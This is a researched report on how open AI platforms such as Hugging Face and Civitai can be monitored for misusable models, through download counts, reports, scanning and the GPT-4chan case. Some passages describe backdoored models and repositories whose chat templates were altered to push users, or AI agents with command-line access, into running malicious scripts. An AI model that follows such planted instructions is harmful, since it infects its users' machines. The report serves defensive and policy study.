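# Monitoring open AI platforms for models and datasets likely to be misused

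## Open platforms, and what "high-risk" can mean on them

Open AI platforms are websites where people publish AI models, and the data used to train them, for anyone to download. Hugging Face, a New York company, runs the largest. Civitai is smaller and specialises in models that generate images. GitHub, Microsoft's software-sharing site, hosts many models alongside ordinary code. Gorwa and Veale (2024), in *Moderating model marketplaces*, place all three in a line of software-sharing sites that goes back to SourceForge in 1999. An open AI platform is usually called a hub for short, and anything it hosts is called an artifact.

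Monitoring a hub for misuse means trying to identify which models and datasets could help someone do serious harm, or already have. Platform staff need this information to decide what to take down, researchers to estimate how large a problem is, and governments to decide whether to legislate. None of them can examine everything, so much of the work is deciding where to look, which depends on what they mean by "high-risk".

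### What a hub holds

A model on a hub is a package of files. The essential ones hold the weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model turns an input into an output. According to *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (Jiang, Synovic and colleagues, 2023), the package can also include the model's architecture, its training dataset, performance figures, a licence and documentation. On Hugging Face the documentation is a model card, a page where the uploader describes the model. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run on their own machine.

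Publishing the weights also lets other people change them. They can train the model further on new material (fine-tuning), merge it with another model, edit its weights directly, or compress it to run on cheaper hardware. Each result is a derivative, which its maker can upload as a new artifact. Jiang and colleagues interviewed 12 people who publish on Hugging Face. Most took a finished model from a hub and fine-tuned it for their own task, and one described using a compressed copy. The sample is very small and drawn from the site's most prolific uploaders, but this practice helps explain why a hub fills up with derivatives of the same popular models.

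A LoRA adapter is even cheaper to make. It is a small file that changes what a base model produces, for instance by teaching an image model one art style or one face. It doesn't work without the base model.

Hugging Face also hosts datasets and Spaces, which are demos that let people use a model in the browser without installing anything. Monitoring a Space is very different from monitoring a downloaded model, because a Space runs on Hugging Face's own machines, where the company could in principle see what people ask of it, while a downloaded model runs wherever its new owner likes. Some early marketplaces offered only hosted models. According to Gorwa and Veale, Algorithmia, founded in 2013, charged a fee each time a customer queried a model through its service, so every use passed through the host.

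Hugging Face has also added storage buckets for large files. According to its documentation, buckets don't keep the change history that lets outsiders see when someone altered the weights or model card in a public repository.

### Publication comes before review

In July 2026 Hugging Face held over 2.9 million models, nearly a million datasets and 1.5 million Spaces, according to *Unmoderated by Design*, a report from the research group AI Forensics (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026). Three years earlier, when Hugging Face was already about fifty times the size of the next largest hub, Jiang and colleagues worked with a set of 63,182 model packages. Since then, Hugging Face has grown by roughly 2,000 to 3,000 models a day.

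Uploaders can create a repository, add models or datasets and make the page public without anyone at Hugging Face approving them first. Hugging Face puts the first duty on uploaders, who must take "appropriate steps" beforehand to reduce the risk that their content "could be used to generate child sexual exploitation material or pro-terror material", according to *Hugging Face Content Policy*, ConductAtlas's archived copy of the rules from August 2026. ConductAtlas, an independent service that tracks companies' terms, indexes this as a duty on Australian users, so it may apply more narrowly than its wording suggests.

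The company acts later, "after receiving and reviewing a report", according to the enforcement passage reproduced in ConductAtlas' *Account Suspension and Termination Authority*. Any visitor can report a repository from a menu on its page, which opens a public discussion, as Hugging Face explains in *Moderation*. An artifact that nobody reports can therefore stay up for a long time without any staff member considering it.

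### Malicious files are a separate problem

A "dangerous model" can mean two different things. One is a malicious file, which attacks the person who downloads and opens it. Jiang and colleagues describe several kinds from the security literature, including models with malware hidden in their weights, which a program later extracts and runs, and backdoored models, which score well on standard tests but misbehave on inputs the attacker has chosen. Some backdoors survive when a developer fine-tunes the model for another purpose. Defences against these files come from computer security.

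Monitoring for misuse concerns the other kind of artifact, which works as its user intends but harms someone else. For example, an image model that makes a fake nude from a classmate's photograph may be safe for the computer it runs on, so a virus scanner would find nothing wrong with it.

The two overlap in places. Hugging Face treats both as grounds for action, and the wording archived at ConductAtlas covers malicious code and attempts to manipulate the Hub's metrics. Uploaders of either kind can benefit from a download count that makes the artifact look trusted.

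### Misuse potential and misuse record

Suppose a company publishes a strong general-purpose language model that can write fluent fraudulent letters in thirty languages. By the end of the day, thousands of people have it and none has used it to defraud anyone. The model has considerable misuse potential, meaning the harm it could help someone do, but no misuse record, meaning evidence that somebody has already used it to do harm.

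On image hubs, by contrast, an adapter with almost no capability can be used to harm real people. A LoRA adapter trained on photographs of one woman only makes the people in an image model's pictures look like her, so a test for dangerous capabilities would not flag it. Yet people can use such adapters to make non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), sexual images of a real person that are made or shared without that person's consent. Maiberg (2025), in *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*, wrote that his outlet, the technology news site 404 Media, had repeatedly shown people using Civitai to generate such material.

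Even so, that record is for a class of adapters and does not automatically apply to every file in it. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* acknowledges that a model of a real person's likeness can be used lawfully. Such a model produces sexual images only if its user asks for them.

A record of misuse builds up only after someone has been harmed and someone else has traced the harm to an artifact, so an empty record may mean that nobody abused it or that nobody looked. Potential for misuse can be measured on the day of release, but an unfiltered ranking by potential would put many of the most useful models at the top, since the abilities that make them useful are often the ones a criminal would want.

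The potential for misuse can also come from combining a model with a dataset. Gorwa and Veale describe GPT-4chan, a hate-speech model that a YouTuber made in 2022 by training GPT-J, an ordinary open language model, on a published dataset of more than 130 million posts from an extremist message board. Researchers had uses for both GPT-J and the dataset, so a reviewer who judged each alone could reasonably have left both online.

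### The signals

A signal is an observable fact that helps to estimate potential or record. Six come up again and again:

- Downloads indicate how far an artifact has spread, although a hub counts requests for files and cannot count people or purposes.
- Reports mark the artifacts that some visitor found objectionable enough to flag.
- The uploader's description, meaning the name, tags and model card, gives the purpose that the uploader is willing to state in public.
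- The family tree links an artifact to the models and datasets it came from and to its own derivatives, and so hints at which abilities it inherited.
- Observed use is direct evidence of what people do with an artifact, whether on the platform or out in the world.
- Capability tests put the model itself to harmful tasks under controlled conditions and measure how well it performs.

Download counts indicate how many people might be affected if a model or dataset has a high potential for misuse or a substantial record of misuse, but they are not evidence of either. Observed use is the best evidence of a record, and capability tests are the best evidence of potential. The remaining signals are easier to collect but less direct.

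Hugging Face described a similar but shorter list in its approach to moderation. The company said it would consider an artifact's origin, how its developers handle it and how people have used it. Origin corresponds to the family tree, and use to observed use. The developers' handling includes the description and any access restrictions the uploader has set. The list omits capability testing, which is understandable for a host with millions of artifacts and a small staff.

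The information uploaders supply can be unreliable even when they act in good faith. Jiang and colleagues' interviewees complained of missing information about models and of gaps between claimed and actual performance. If careful, honest engineers leave out where a model came from, monitors can infer little from a blank entry in its family tree.

### What a platform can do about a risky artifact

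ConductAtlas' *Restricted Content Categories Including Minor Safety and Privacy* quotes Hugging Face's rules, which cover, among other things, hate speech, harassment, terrorist content, breaches of privacy, any sexual content involving minors, and sexual content "used for harassment, bullying, or created without explicit consent". Hugging Face also reserves the right to moderate other material as machine learning advances, but ConductAtlas notes that this clause includes no criteria or notice procedure.

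The mildest response to a breach is for Hugging Face staff to ask the uploader for "collaboration or modifications", which might mean a fuller model card or a change to the files. Staff can also add a "Not for All Audiences" tag, which puts a click-through warning in front of the page. "Unranking" leaves the artifact in place but makes it harder to find. Hugging Face may go further and restrict interactions with the content, disable access to it or remove it, and suspend or terminate the account.

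Gating, which requires users to identify themselves or accept terms before they can download, does not appear by name among these measures. The uploader normally controls it, so a platform that wants an artifact gated asks the uploader to turn it on. Gorwa and Veale count gating among the practices the industry has developed in response to demands for moderation. It is the only measure that keeps the artifact available while recording who downloaded it.

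ConductAtlas found no stated notice period before a suspension and no deadline for answering a complaint about one. In copyright disputes, however, the original claimant has 14 US business days to go to court after Hugging Face passes on a valid counter-notice.

In 2025 Civitai went from restricting content that depicted real people to banning it, and the firms that process its payments had the most leverage over that change. It first stopped creators from earning money on such content and made it harder to find, as 404 Media reported in *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*. Then Civitai's *Policy Update* (2025), dated May 22, announced: "Real-person likeness content is no longer permitted on Civitai." The ban applies "regardless of context or rating", so it covers celebrities, private individuals, and even fan art of a film character if the picture shows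 the actor who played him. Civitai said it had to finish the change that week to keep talks with payment companies going, and it also cited the Take It Down Act, which the US president had just signed.

Even a well-worded ban does not make all the banned material unavailable. Civitai let uploaders keep access to their banned files for a short time, and 404 Media later found mirrors of Civitai models (copies under other accounts or on other hubs) on Hugging Face. Deepfake requests and the responses to them were still available on Civitai in early 2026, according to MIT Technology Review, as reported in Biometric Update's *AI platforms flippant about stopping deepfake porn; authorities stepping in*.

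### Why a model is harder to judge than a post

A moderator reviewing a post can see all of the content, even if it is hard to decide whether it breaks the rules. But a model's outputs do not exist until someone asks for them, and the next user may ask for something no moderator thought to try. Hugging Face made this point in *Announcing our new Community Policy* (2023), arguing that the risks of machine-learning artifacts call for deeper analysis than those of static content.

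Gorwa and Veale attribute the difficulty to models being both content and tools. A model is partly content because it can memorise or reconstruct material from its training data, and to that extent a platform can treat it like a file that contains something illegal. As a tool, the same model can serve toxic-speech research or a harassment campaign, and unlike a single post, it can produce harmful material in bulk. Its maker need not intend any of this, since others can turn a general-purpose model into a harmful one. When Hugging Face blocked GPT-4chan, one user objected that "a model is a tool". The objection has some force, because the platform was restricting the model based on what people might do with it.

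That argument is weaker for narrower tools. Bouchaud and Semenzin report that Hugging Face hosts models built specifically to undress people in photographs, which have few innocent uses. GitHub's rule, *Synthetic Media and AI Tools*, reflects this distinction by prohibiting projects that are designed for, or encourage, the making of NCII, child sexual abuse material or violent extremist propaganda. Its staff judge each project in context, including how its makers have configured and marketed it. Civitai bans likenesses of real people, so its moderators need only decide whether a model depicts a real person. This is quicker and more predictable, but it also removes many models that harmed nobody.

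From December 2, 2026, the EU will restrict AI systems based on both their purpose and their potential for misuse. It will prohibit systems designed to create non-consensual intimate content, as well as systems without reasonable safeguards against producing it. Bouchaud and Semenzin describe the ban as aimed at the companies that develop such systems and the users who make the images. A hub that stores someone else's model weights does not clearly belong to either group.

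General-purpose models are the hard cases. The uploader of a capable image editor may sincerely describe it in the model card as a tool for removing backgrounds and restoring old photographs. GitHub's questions about configuration and marketing would then reveal no problem, even though the editor might still make a fake nude of a stranger on request.

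## A fake OpenAI model: what download counts measure

In late April 2026, OpenAI released Privacy Filter, an open-weight model that finds and redacts personal information in text (The Hacker News, 2026). Within about two weeks, someone had uploaded an imitation to Hugging Face. Its model card copied OpenAI's almost word for word but added an instruction to run an included script. On Windows, the script downloaded a program that stole saved passwords, browser sessions and cryptocurrency wallets.

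By May 7 the imitation was first on Hugging Face's trending list. The security company HiddenLayer found it that day and alerted Hugging Face, which took it down. According to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository* (2026), the imitation had received about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours.

A download count does not show how many victims there were. Fadilpašić, in *A fake OpenAI repository has taken top spot on Hugging Face*, a news story for TechRadar, presented the downloads as more than 240,000 computers. The Russian security magazine Хакер, in *Фальшивый репозиторий OpenAI в Hugging Face занял первое место в рейтинге* (2026), called the real scale of the campaign unclear.

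On the day of the discovery, HiddenLayer described the downloads as "likely artificially inflated". By the next day, after its researchers had looked at the 667 accounts behind the likes, it had changed "likely" to "almost certainly". The names of 504 accounts consisted of a first name, a last name and some digits, and another 153 combined an adjective, a noun and digits. The other ten fitted neither pattern.

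This is good evidence that the likes were fake. The evidence about the downloads is weaker because HiddenLayer published no similar breakdown of them. Someone who arranges 657 false likes probably inflates downloads too, but nobody outside Hugging Face can say whether the real number was 200,000 or 200.

Some of the fake accounts also followed a second uploader, which led HiddenLayer to six more repositories under that uploader's account. These contained nearly the same malicious script and had been online since April 24.

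Even if all 244,000 downloads were real, they would not mean 244,000 infections, because the attack worked only if the victim ran the script on Windows. On Linux and macOS, it failed silently.

### What counts as a download

Large models are split into several files, and some uploaders provide the same weights in more than one format. If Hugging Face counted every file, one person downloading a large model would be counted several times. It therefore counts only requests for certain files, which it calls query files, as Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats* explains. The usual query file is config.json, a small text file that describes how the model is built. Software libraries can set their own rule; for models made with the NeMo library, for example, Hugging Face counts requests for files ending in .nemo.

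Hugging Face adds one to the download count for each request for a query file. It counts both GET requests, which retrieve a file, and HEAD requests, which retrieve only information about the file, such as its size. A program that checks whether its stored copy is current can therefore add to the count without downloading anything.

Hugging Face's download figures are also "not deduplicated by user," according to its *Publisher Analytics*, so a student who loads the same model into a fresh online notebook every weekday adds about twenty downloads a month.

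Hugging Face has special rules for counting downloads of two common types of model. GGUF is a format that packs a language model into a single file for use on a home computer. Uploaders often offer one model at several levels of compression, each as its own GGUF file. Hugging Face counts every file downloaded, so copying a whole repository with ten versions adds ten downloads. It accepts this because most people take only one file. For image models tagged for Diffusers, a widely used image-generation library, it counts both requests made through the library and weight files people download by hand. This rule covers many LoRA adapters.

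Hugging Face's counting rules miss some downloads altogether. In the forum thread *Downloads not being tracked*, a publisher of several LoRA adapters complained that only some displayed a download count. In another, *HuggingFace model downloads are not counted*, the publisher of an unusual model reported that Hugging Face ignored downloads of the model itself but counted those of a dummy config file. These are individual complaints, but they mean that a zero beside an adapter is weak evidence that nobody has it. Many deepfake models are adapters, so this matters when counting their downloads.

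Datasets follow a different rule. According to Hugging Face's *Datasets Download Stats*, all the files that one internet address fetches from a dataset within five minutes count as a single download. Two colleagues who share an office connection could therefore be counted once, and one person who resumes a download after lunch could be counted twice. Before September 2024, Hugging Face counted only datasets loaded through its own software library and missed manual downloads. A jump in a dataset's count that autumn may therefore reflect the new counting method rather than more downloads.

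The table works through some cases.

| What happens | Added to the count |
|---|---|
| Someone downloads one GGUF file | 1 |
| Someone copies a repository with ten GGUF versions of a model | 10 |
| A program asks whether config.json has changed and downloads nothing | 1 |
| A company downloads a model once and runs it for a million customers | 1 |
| Someone fetches every file in a dataset within five minutes | 1 |
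| Someone fetches only the weights of a model that the rules don't cover | 0 |

### Thirty days or all time

Hugging Face keeps two download totals for each model. The "downloads" field in its API covers only the last 30 days. A reply in the forum thread *Model download statistics* explained this to a researcher who could not understand why a popular speech model was losing downloads. The all-time total is a separate field that users have to request.

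The all-time download total should only rise, but in June 2026 it fell for three major models, according to daily readings a developer posted in *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models* (2026). Between June 8 and June 13, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's total went from 6.69 million to 6.00 million, a loss of about 10 percent. The other two lost 9 and 4 percent. A Hugging Face maintainer called it a known issue that the team was working on, but didn't give a cause.

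Hugging Face doesn't publish a daily download history for other people's models, so outside monitors have to record the total each day and subtract the previous day's. If Hugging Face revises the total downwards, the monitor records negative downloads for that day. If it revises one model's total upwards, the correction looks like a sudden surge of interest.

### Machines, caches and copies

A large share of download requests are automated. Developers set up tests that reload a model each time they change their code. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) found that these tests skew raw counts heavily towards models from before 2023. For example, the tests for vLLM, a program for running language models, automatically download OPT-125M, a small older model that few people use for anything else.

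*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) describes the same effect across model sizes. A model with 1.5 billion parameters routinely gets 10 to 50 times as many downloads as one with 400 billion. It is cheaper to run and more convenient for automated tests. Ranking by downloads therefore tends to put small models above larger, usually more capable ones, so it is a poor way to look for misuse potential.

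Other practices lower the download count. A company that copies a model to its own servers may never contact Hugging Face again, however many people it serves. Cloud providers also keep stored copies, and some users get models from other hubs, such as the Chinese site ModelScope. Lambert and Brand compared downloads with traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to models hosted by various companies. By January 2026, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash, released the month before, accounted for 27.2 percent of the open-model traffic they tracked there, but it did not have a matching number of downloads on Hugging Face.

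When someone converts a model to a compressed GGUF copy and uploads it, downloads of the copy are added to the new page's total, not the original's. Longpre and colleagues found that, among models created between August 2024 and August 2025, 16.4 percent of downloads went to lmstudio-community, an account that repackages other developers' models, compared with 9.6 percent for DeepSeek, the most downloaded original developer. The researchers sometimes credit downloads of a copy to the copy and sometimes to the original model, and consider either choice valid. Anyone counting downloads of uncensored models has to make the same choice.

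### How the researchers cleaned the data

*Economies of Open Intelligence* has nine authors, four of whom work at Hugging Face, and uses the company's internal records from June 2020 to August 2025. It counts at most one download per user per day and drops models with fewer than 200 downloads in total. Many of its comparisons also exclude downloads made more than a year after a model's creation, on the grounds that later traffic is mostly automatic. The public can't reproduce the per-user limit, so the research team's public dashboard gives slightly different results.

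Lambert and Brand followed about 1,500 prominent language models, using historical download figures from Hugging Face and then their own daily readings. The historical figures contained large swings that they could not explain, and they filtered out days when a model's figure was more than 2.5 times the interquartile range (the spread of the middle half of its daily figures) away from its usual level. They also excluded derivatives with five or fewer downloads, but a spike in newly uploaded derivatives in June 2024 was still mostly spam.

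Lambert and Brand still defend downloads as a measure because all the usage data they could find correlated strongly with the download figures and showed the same developers and countries gaining. This is a fair argument for their purpose, since a few odd spikes hardly matter among billions of downloads across 1,500 well-known models. It is much weaker for a single obscure repository, where one script can produce most of the count.

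They also devised a way to judge whether a new model's count is unusual, the Relative Adoption Metric. It divides a model's downloads *t* days after release by the tenth-highest figure that leading models of similar size had reached at the same age:

RAM(*m*, *t*) = *D*(*m*, *t*) / *C*₁₀(*b*, *t*)

Here *D* is the model's total downloads so far and *C*₁₀ is the tenth-place download count for its size class *b*. For models with one to five billion parameters, *C*₁₀ was 24,000 at seven days. The fake Privacy Filter's reported count was ten times that after 18 hours. This would have been a reason to look at it but not proof of fraud, since DeepSeek OCR, a genuine model in the same class, scored 12.7 after its first week.

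### Half the downloads go to 2,875 models

Hugging Face hosted 1.88 million models when Longpre and colleagues did their study. The 851,000 that passed their filters accounted for 97.6 percent of all downloads. The team also looked more closely at the 200 most downloaded models in each of 265 weeks. Many models recurred from week to week, so this produced only 2,875 models, which had 49.6 percent of all downloads.

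Hugging Face's spring survey (2026) attributes the 49.6 percent to "the top 200 most downloaded models". That looks like a misreading of the weekly sample, so the paper's figure is safer to use.

A moderation team could review the 2,875 most downloaded models in a few months, but these are mostly general-purpose models, such as BERT, an early Google language model used for search and classification. Their developers are well known and thousands of researchers have already examined them. Narrow tools that exist mainly to hurt somebody are more likely to have fewer downloads. An adapter trained on photographs of one private individual may interest only a few people who know her, and twenty downloads would be enough to do her serious harm. Roughly half of all models have fewer than 200 downloads. A cut-off at that level is sensible for studying the market, but it would remove that adapter before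 anyone looked at it.

Ranking models by all-time downloads also favours old ones. Interest in an open model tends to peak almost immediately after release and lasts about six weeks on average, according to Hugging Face's survey, so a new model may be past its peak before it ranks high enough to be reviewed.

### Faking popularity

In late November 2026, the security company JFrog uncovered a campaign that used at least 3,501 fake Spaces to steer Roblox players towards password-stealing software, according to TechRadar's *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages*. The Spaces led to more than 1,500 GitHub repositories. The accounts behind the repositories had given one another some 340,000 stars (GitHub's equivalent of likes), or about 200 per repository.

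Hugging Face disabled the Spaces after JFrog reported them. Until someone notices that a download total is false, however, visitors see only that total, and so do monitors who sort by popularity.

### Scanning 3.27 million repositories

Malicious files can be found without relying on popularity. In November 2026 a security specialist named Düzgün checked about 3.27 million public repositories on Hugging Face and found five distributing malicious models, according to *Скачанные нейросети сами предлагают запустить троян* (2026), a report on the Russian technology site iXBT. The five had 2,428 downloads in total, too few for any download ranking to have brought them to anyone's attention.

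Two of the five repositories contained a hidden Windows program that could steal passwords, record keystrokes and take pictures through the webcam. The attackers had also altered the chat template, the text that controls how software presents a conversation to the model, so that each answer began with a command for the user to run. Chatting with the model did not infect a computer unless the user copied and ran the command. The other three were designed to make AI agents with access to a computer's command line download and run a script on their own. Düzgün could not determine what that script did.

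The scan was feasible because it never had to run a model. Düzgün's tool looks for executable code where a file should hold only weights, and for suspicious instructions in the chat template. *免費本地AI藏致命木馬*, by the Hong Kong journalist 黃, credits the work to a research group called Malspark and adds that the tool can check the relevant parts of a file remotely, without downloading gigabytes of weights.

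黃 also gives a later total of 2,807 downloads by November 29, by which time Hugging Face had removed all five. This total has the usual weaknesses of download counts. It must also include some downloads of harmless versions, because the attackers first published clean files, presented as uncensored models to attract users, and changed the chat template only on November 26.

Scanning also misses malicious uploads. In February 2025, Help Net Security's *Malicious ML models found on Hugging Face Hub* reported on two models that would have given an outsider control of the user's computer. Hugging Face's own scanner had flagged neither, and they appear to have been online for more than eight months. Hugging Face then removed them and improved the scanner. The fake Privacy Filter would also have been hard to catch because its script did not contain the password-stealing program. The script fetched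 that program from elsewhere, so the attackers could replace the program without changing the repository. The five in 3.27 million are only those that one tool found, so the true number is probably higher.

### Why misuse has no equivalent test

Examining a file can show whether it attacks the person who opens it. HiddenLayer could run the fake Privacy Filter's program on an isolated machine and watch it send out the data it had collected. Another laboratory repeating the test would get the same result, regardless of who had downloaded the file or why. The intent behind a file can remain unclear, and the two models from 2025 may have been a researcher's experiment, as the analyst who found them suspected. But a file that gives a stranger control of a computer is dangerous whoever wrote it, so Hugging Face can remove it without establishing why it was made.

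Misuse potential is different, because no part of a model's weights corresponds to fraud or harassment. The same weights let a language model write a convincing letter from a bank or to one. An examiner has to run the model, choose which requests to try and decide how good an answer must be before it counts as dangerous. Two careful examiners could disagree at each step, and both would spend far longer on one model than Düzgün's tool spends on a repository.

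Someone who downloads a malicious file is a possible victim. If Hugging Face removes a repository with 2,428 downloads, there are roughly 2,428 people to warn at most, unless some of them passed the file on. Someone who downloads a model with high misuse potential may be a potential offender, but could equally be a researcher, a hobbyist or an automated test. The download count for such a model doesn't limit the possible harm, because one person can produce thousands of abusive images with a single copy. Many other downloaders may produce none.

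A download count is evidence of exposure. If a model has a million downloads over several months, from a publisher with no sign of manipulation, it has very probably spread too far for its removal to have much effect. That is a good reason to examine it early, and before a similar model with fifty downloads. The count does not show how many people have the model, why they wanted it or whether they have hurt anyone.

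Hugging Face has more detailed download data than the counts it publishes. It can export logs of individual requests, each with the country, the software that made the request, and a disguised identifier for the user or internet address. An investigator could use these logs to distinguish a thousand people from one script making a thousand requests. Hugging Face sells them as an add-on to its Enterprise Plus plan, and only for an organisation's own models and datasets.

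## GPT-4chan: what misuse reports can and cannot find

A misuse report comes from someone who has looked at an artifact and objects to it, so unlike a download count, it can give staff a reason they can verify. GPT-4chan, the hate-speech model mentioned earlier, is an unusually well-documented example because much of the argument over it took place on its own page.

### The bots and the upload

On June 3, 2022, Yannic Kilcher, the AI researcher and YouTuber who had made the model, released a video about it. He had already deployed it on 4chan's "politically incorrect" board, whose posts he had used to train it. Nine bots posted about 15,000 times in 24 hours, more than a tenth of all posts on the board that day, according to Vice's *AI Trained on 4Chan Becomes ‘Hate Speech Machine’* (2022). Over several days the total passed 30,000, according to Andrey Kurenkov in The Gradient (2022), an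 online magazine about AI. Both figures come from Kilcher.

The board's users noticed that someone apparently in the Seychelles was posting in every thread, and they soon concluded from the volume that it was a bot. They had little chance of knowing which model was writing the posts until Kilcher announced it.

Along with the video, Kilcher uploaded the weights to Hugging Face, published code for running the model on a server and opened a website where anyone could try it. He did not release the code for the bots. His model card warned that the model would very probably produce hate speech and advised against using it in the real world without strict limits.

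### Gated, then blocked

Lauren Oakden-Rayner, a doctor and AI safety researcher in Australia, saw the upload the same day and asked on Twitter whether Margaret Mitchell, a researcher at Hugging Face, knew about it. Some of Mitchell's colleagues did, because Kilcher had contacted the company a few weeks before the release. A staff member later acknowledged this in *Conditions for availability*, a discussion on the model's page. The complaints therefore gave Hugging Face little new information about the model's existence or origin, but they led staff to reconsider a decision they had already made.

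Kathryn Cramer, a graduate student at the University of Vermont, posted an early complaint on the page, *Decision to Post*, under the name KCramer. She did not mind Kilcher training or testing the model, but objected to him letting it post unfiltered more than 30,000 times. She later tried the online demo four times, starting from harmless tweets, and got offensive replies three times. She estimated from this that perhaps 20,000 of the bots' posts were toxic. Four trials are far too few to support that estimate, but staff could easily repeat her test.

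Oakden-Rayner asked Hugging Face to control access the way medical databases do, by requiring applicants to describe their research and sign an agreement. Kilcher replied that the hub was only storage. He challenged her to name a harm that GPT-4chan made possible and older open models did not.

Three days after the release, Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, wrote in the discussion that the 4chan experiment was "pretty bad and inappropriate" but that the company had decided to keep the model after a long internal debate. The model card and video carried clear warnings, and Hugging Face had switched off the widget that let visitors try the model on its page. Other users replied that downloads were a greater risk than the widget, since someone with a copy of the model could automate its use. They asked Hugging Face to suspend downloads until it could gate the model.

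Within three weeks of the release, staff rushed out the gating feature, applied it to GPT-4chan, and then disabled downloads altogether. Gorwa and Veale point out that Hugging Face had no content policy at the time that covered such a case, so its staff were working out the principles as they went. Staff described three priorities: open research, preventing the spread of content that directly hurts people, and working with the developer. They first tried working with the developer, asking Kilcher to change the page. When time ran out, they decided that the harm outweighed the value to research.

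Hugging Face later made the block indefinite because staff "couldn't identify a licensing / gating mechanism" that would limit the model to research. They also said they should have asked Kilcher to delay the release. Kilcher's Hugging Face profile still lists the page, which staff wanted to keep public for the discussion.

By the time of the block, the model had more than 1,400 downloads, and several people had put copies on other sites. Kurenkov wrote that these downloads clearly did not come from academics intending to do research. A download count doesn't show who downloaded the model or why, although he may well have been right about many of the downloads.

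### The arguments, tested

Kilcher's main defence, as he told Vice, was that his critics could point to "absolutely zero instances of actual harm". But no one had studied the people who read the posts, so the lack of documented harm was weak evidence that the posts were harmless. The claim that they had caused harm was no better supported. The Next Web quoted Roman Ring, a DeepMind engineer, who thought it "not impossible" that the bots had pushed somebody over the edge.

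Os Keyes, a researcher at the University of Washington, answered that the harm was foreseeable and that nobody should have to wait for it to happen. This is a better argument because it rests on the potential for misuse, and the bots had given some evidence of that by letting one man produce a tenth of a busy forum's posts. That evidence does not extend far beyond 4chan. Kilcher said that most websites require logins that would have stopped his bots, and that even 4chan eventually blocked him. He also said the model was hard to aim at a particular target, but neither he nor his critics published a test of that claim.

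Kilcher also argued that anyone could do the same with GPT-J, GPT-2 or a list of swear words. The list was a poor comparison because it cannot reply to people. GPT-J was a better one because both it and the 4chan dataset were already public. Kurenkov replied that Kilcher had done the work for everyone else. The project had taken about three months and produced a finished model with instructions for running it. Kilcher conceded that the effect of releasing more information was "never exactly zero", but doubted it was significant. The underlying disagreement was about how much time and skill the download saved, which nobody measured.

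Delangue argued for keeping the model because he thought it could help researchers study sites such as 4chan, whose text sometimes ends up in the training data of other language models. He also cited its score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. It scored slightly higher than GPT-J and GPT-3.

Kurenkov explained why that score meant little. On the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, all three models did worse than random guessing because they had learned popular false beliefs from human writing and tended to choose them. If further training makes a model forget some of those beliefs, its answers become more random and its score goes up. Kurenkov thought training GPT-J on random strings would raise the score further. He did not test this, but his explanation fits the scores. When models write their own answers, the test counts a true but irrelevant reply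 as truthful, which may also have helped GPT-4chan. Kurenkov said he had not seen Kilcher present the result as a flaw in the test, though Kilcher did tell Vice that the results had "exposed weaknesses in current benchmarks".

The research case was stronger in hate-speech detection. Kurenkov listed four papers in which researchers had trained or used models to generate hate speech, partly to produce examples for detection systems. GPT-4chan could have saved such researchers some time. But all four teams had published useful work without releasing a model trained to generate hate speech. Kilcher asked researchers to contact him for the logs of his bots' conversations, and he could have shared the weights in the same way.

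Gating could not have ensured research-only use, as Hugging Face wanted, because an approved researcher can still pass on the file. A gate can discourage casual users, but the contact details it collects on Hugging Face normally go to the uploader, who in this case had also run the bots. Because copies were already on other sites, a strict gate would have achieved little more than the block did.

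Hugging Face's notice on the disabled model was less well reasoned. It defined misuse as deliberately generating harmful content on websites that prohibit bots. Kilcher had rightly objected to tying misuse to other sites' terms. Under the notice's definition, a harassment campaign on a site that permits bots would not count as misuse.

### How reporting works now

Hugging Face announced a flagging feature in its *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3* in 2023. Users must log in and select one of four reasons: an ethical issue, a legal issue, "not working" or other. They then write a description, which the company asks them to make as full as possible. Each report opens a public discussion, where the company asks the uploader to make reasonable efforts to respond.

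In many cases, staff make no decision. Hugging Face says it prefers users and uploaders to settle disputes themselves, "intervening only when necessary". When the community flags a model as high-risk, staff can use the measures described earlier or ask the uploader to make it private.

People can also report content privately. In *Illegal or restricted content*, the staff member no-mad told the owner of a Space that Hugging Face had flagged it after a private report about images in its gallery. The owner could still edit the Space. To get it reinstated, they had to remove the reported images or add safeguards, then reply to the message. Uploaders who disagree with a decision can complain to Hugging Face's legal team. If that fails, they can go to a certified out-of-court dispute body under the EU's Digital Services Act, according to a clause quoted by ConductAtlas.

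### What Hugging Face publishes

Hugging Face appears to have published only one count of user reports, in *Reports on the Hub*, an undated blog post that cites research from 2024. The total was 565 reports, open and closed, across 774,384 public repositories, or about one for every 1,370. Of the reports, 436 concerned models and 129 concerned datasets. Community members, often the uploaders themselves, closed most of the reports without staff involvement.

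This figure is not a count of misuse, because some reports only asked an uploader to add a missing "Not for All Audiences" tag. In one case the uploader apologised and added it. The figure also omits Spaces and private reports. The post does not give the number of reports that led to a removal, so readers cannot calculate how often staff agreed with the person reporting.

Hugging Face separately publishes the formal takedown requests it receives. Its *Takedown notices* lists 15, dated June 2022 to July 2024. Most came from companies and rights holders, including Meta, Stability AI and the Pokémon Company. GPT-4chan is not on the list, which is therefore not a complete record of what Hugging Face has disabled.

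More complete figures should come from the Digital Services Act, which requires online services to publish data on their content moderation at least once a year. The deadline for the first reports in a common format was in late February 2026, according to the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity on content moderation* (2026). Hugging Face knew about the requirement, having suggested in its *2024 DSA Response* (2024) that the Commission provide a script to turn the spreadsheets into readable documents. No such report from Hugging Face could be found, so how many misuse reports it receives, how quickly it deals with them and how many it upholds remain unknown.

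### Who notices, and who can't

GPT-4chan attracted complaints because its maker, Kilcher, advertised it. His video had 143,000 views within weeks, and Oakden-Rayner warned in her first message that his large audience would send traffic to the model. On June 21, hundreds of AI researchers and developers signed a statement condemning its deployment. An identical model uploaded without publicity, under a dull name and with an empty model card, might have attracted no reports. Kilcher's frank description also made his model easy to object to, so ranking models by number of reports would put those from honest uploaders above those from evasive ones.

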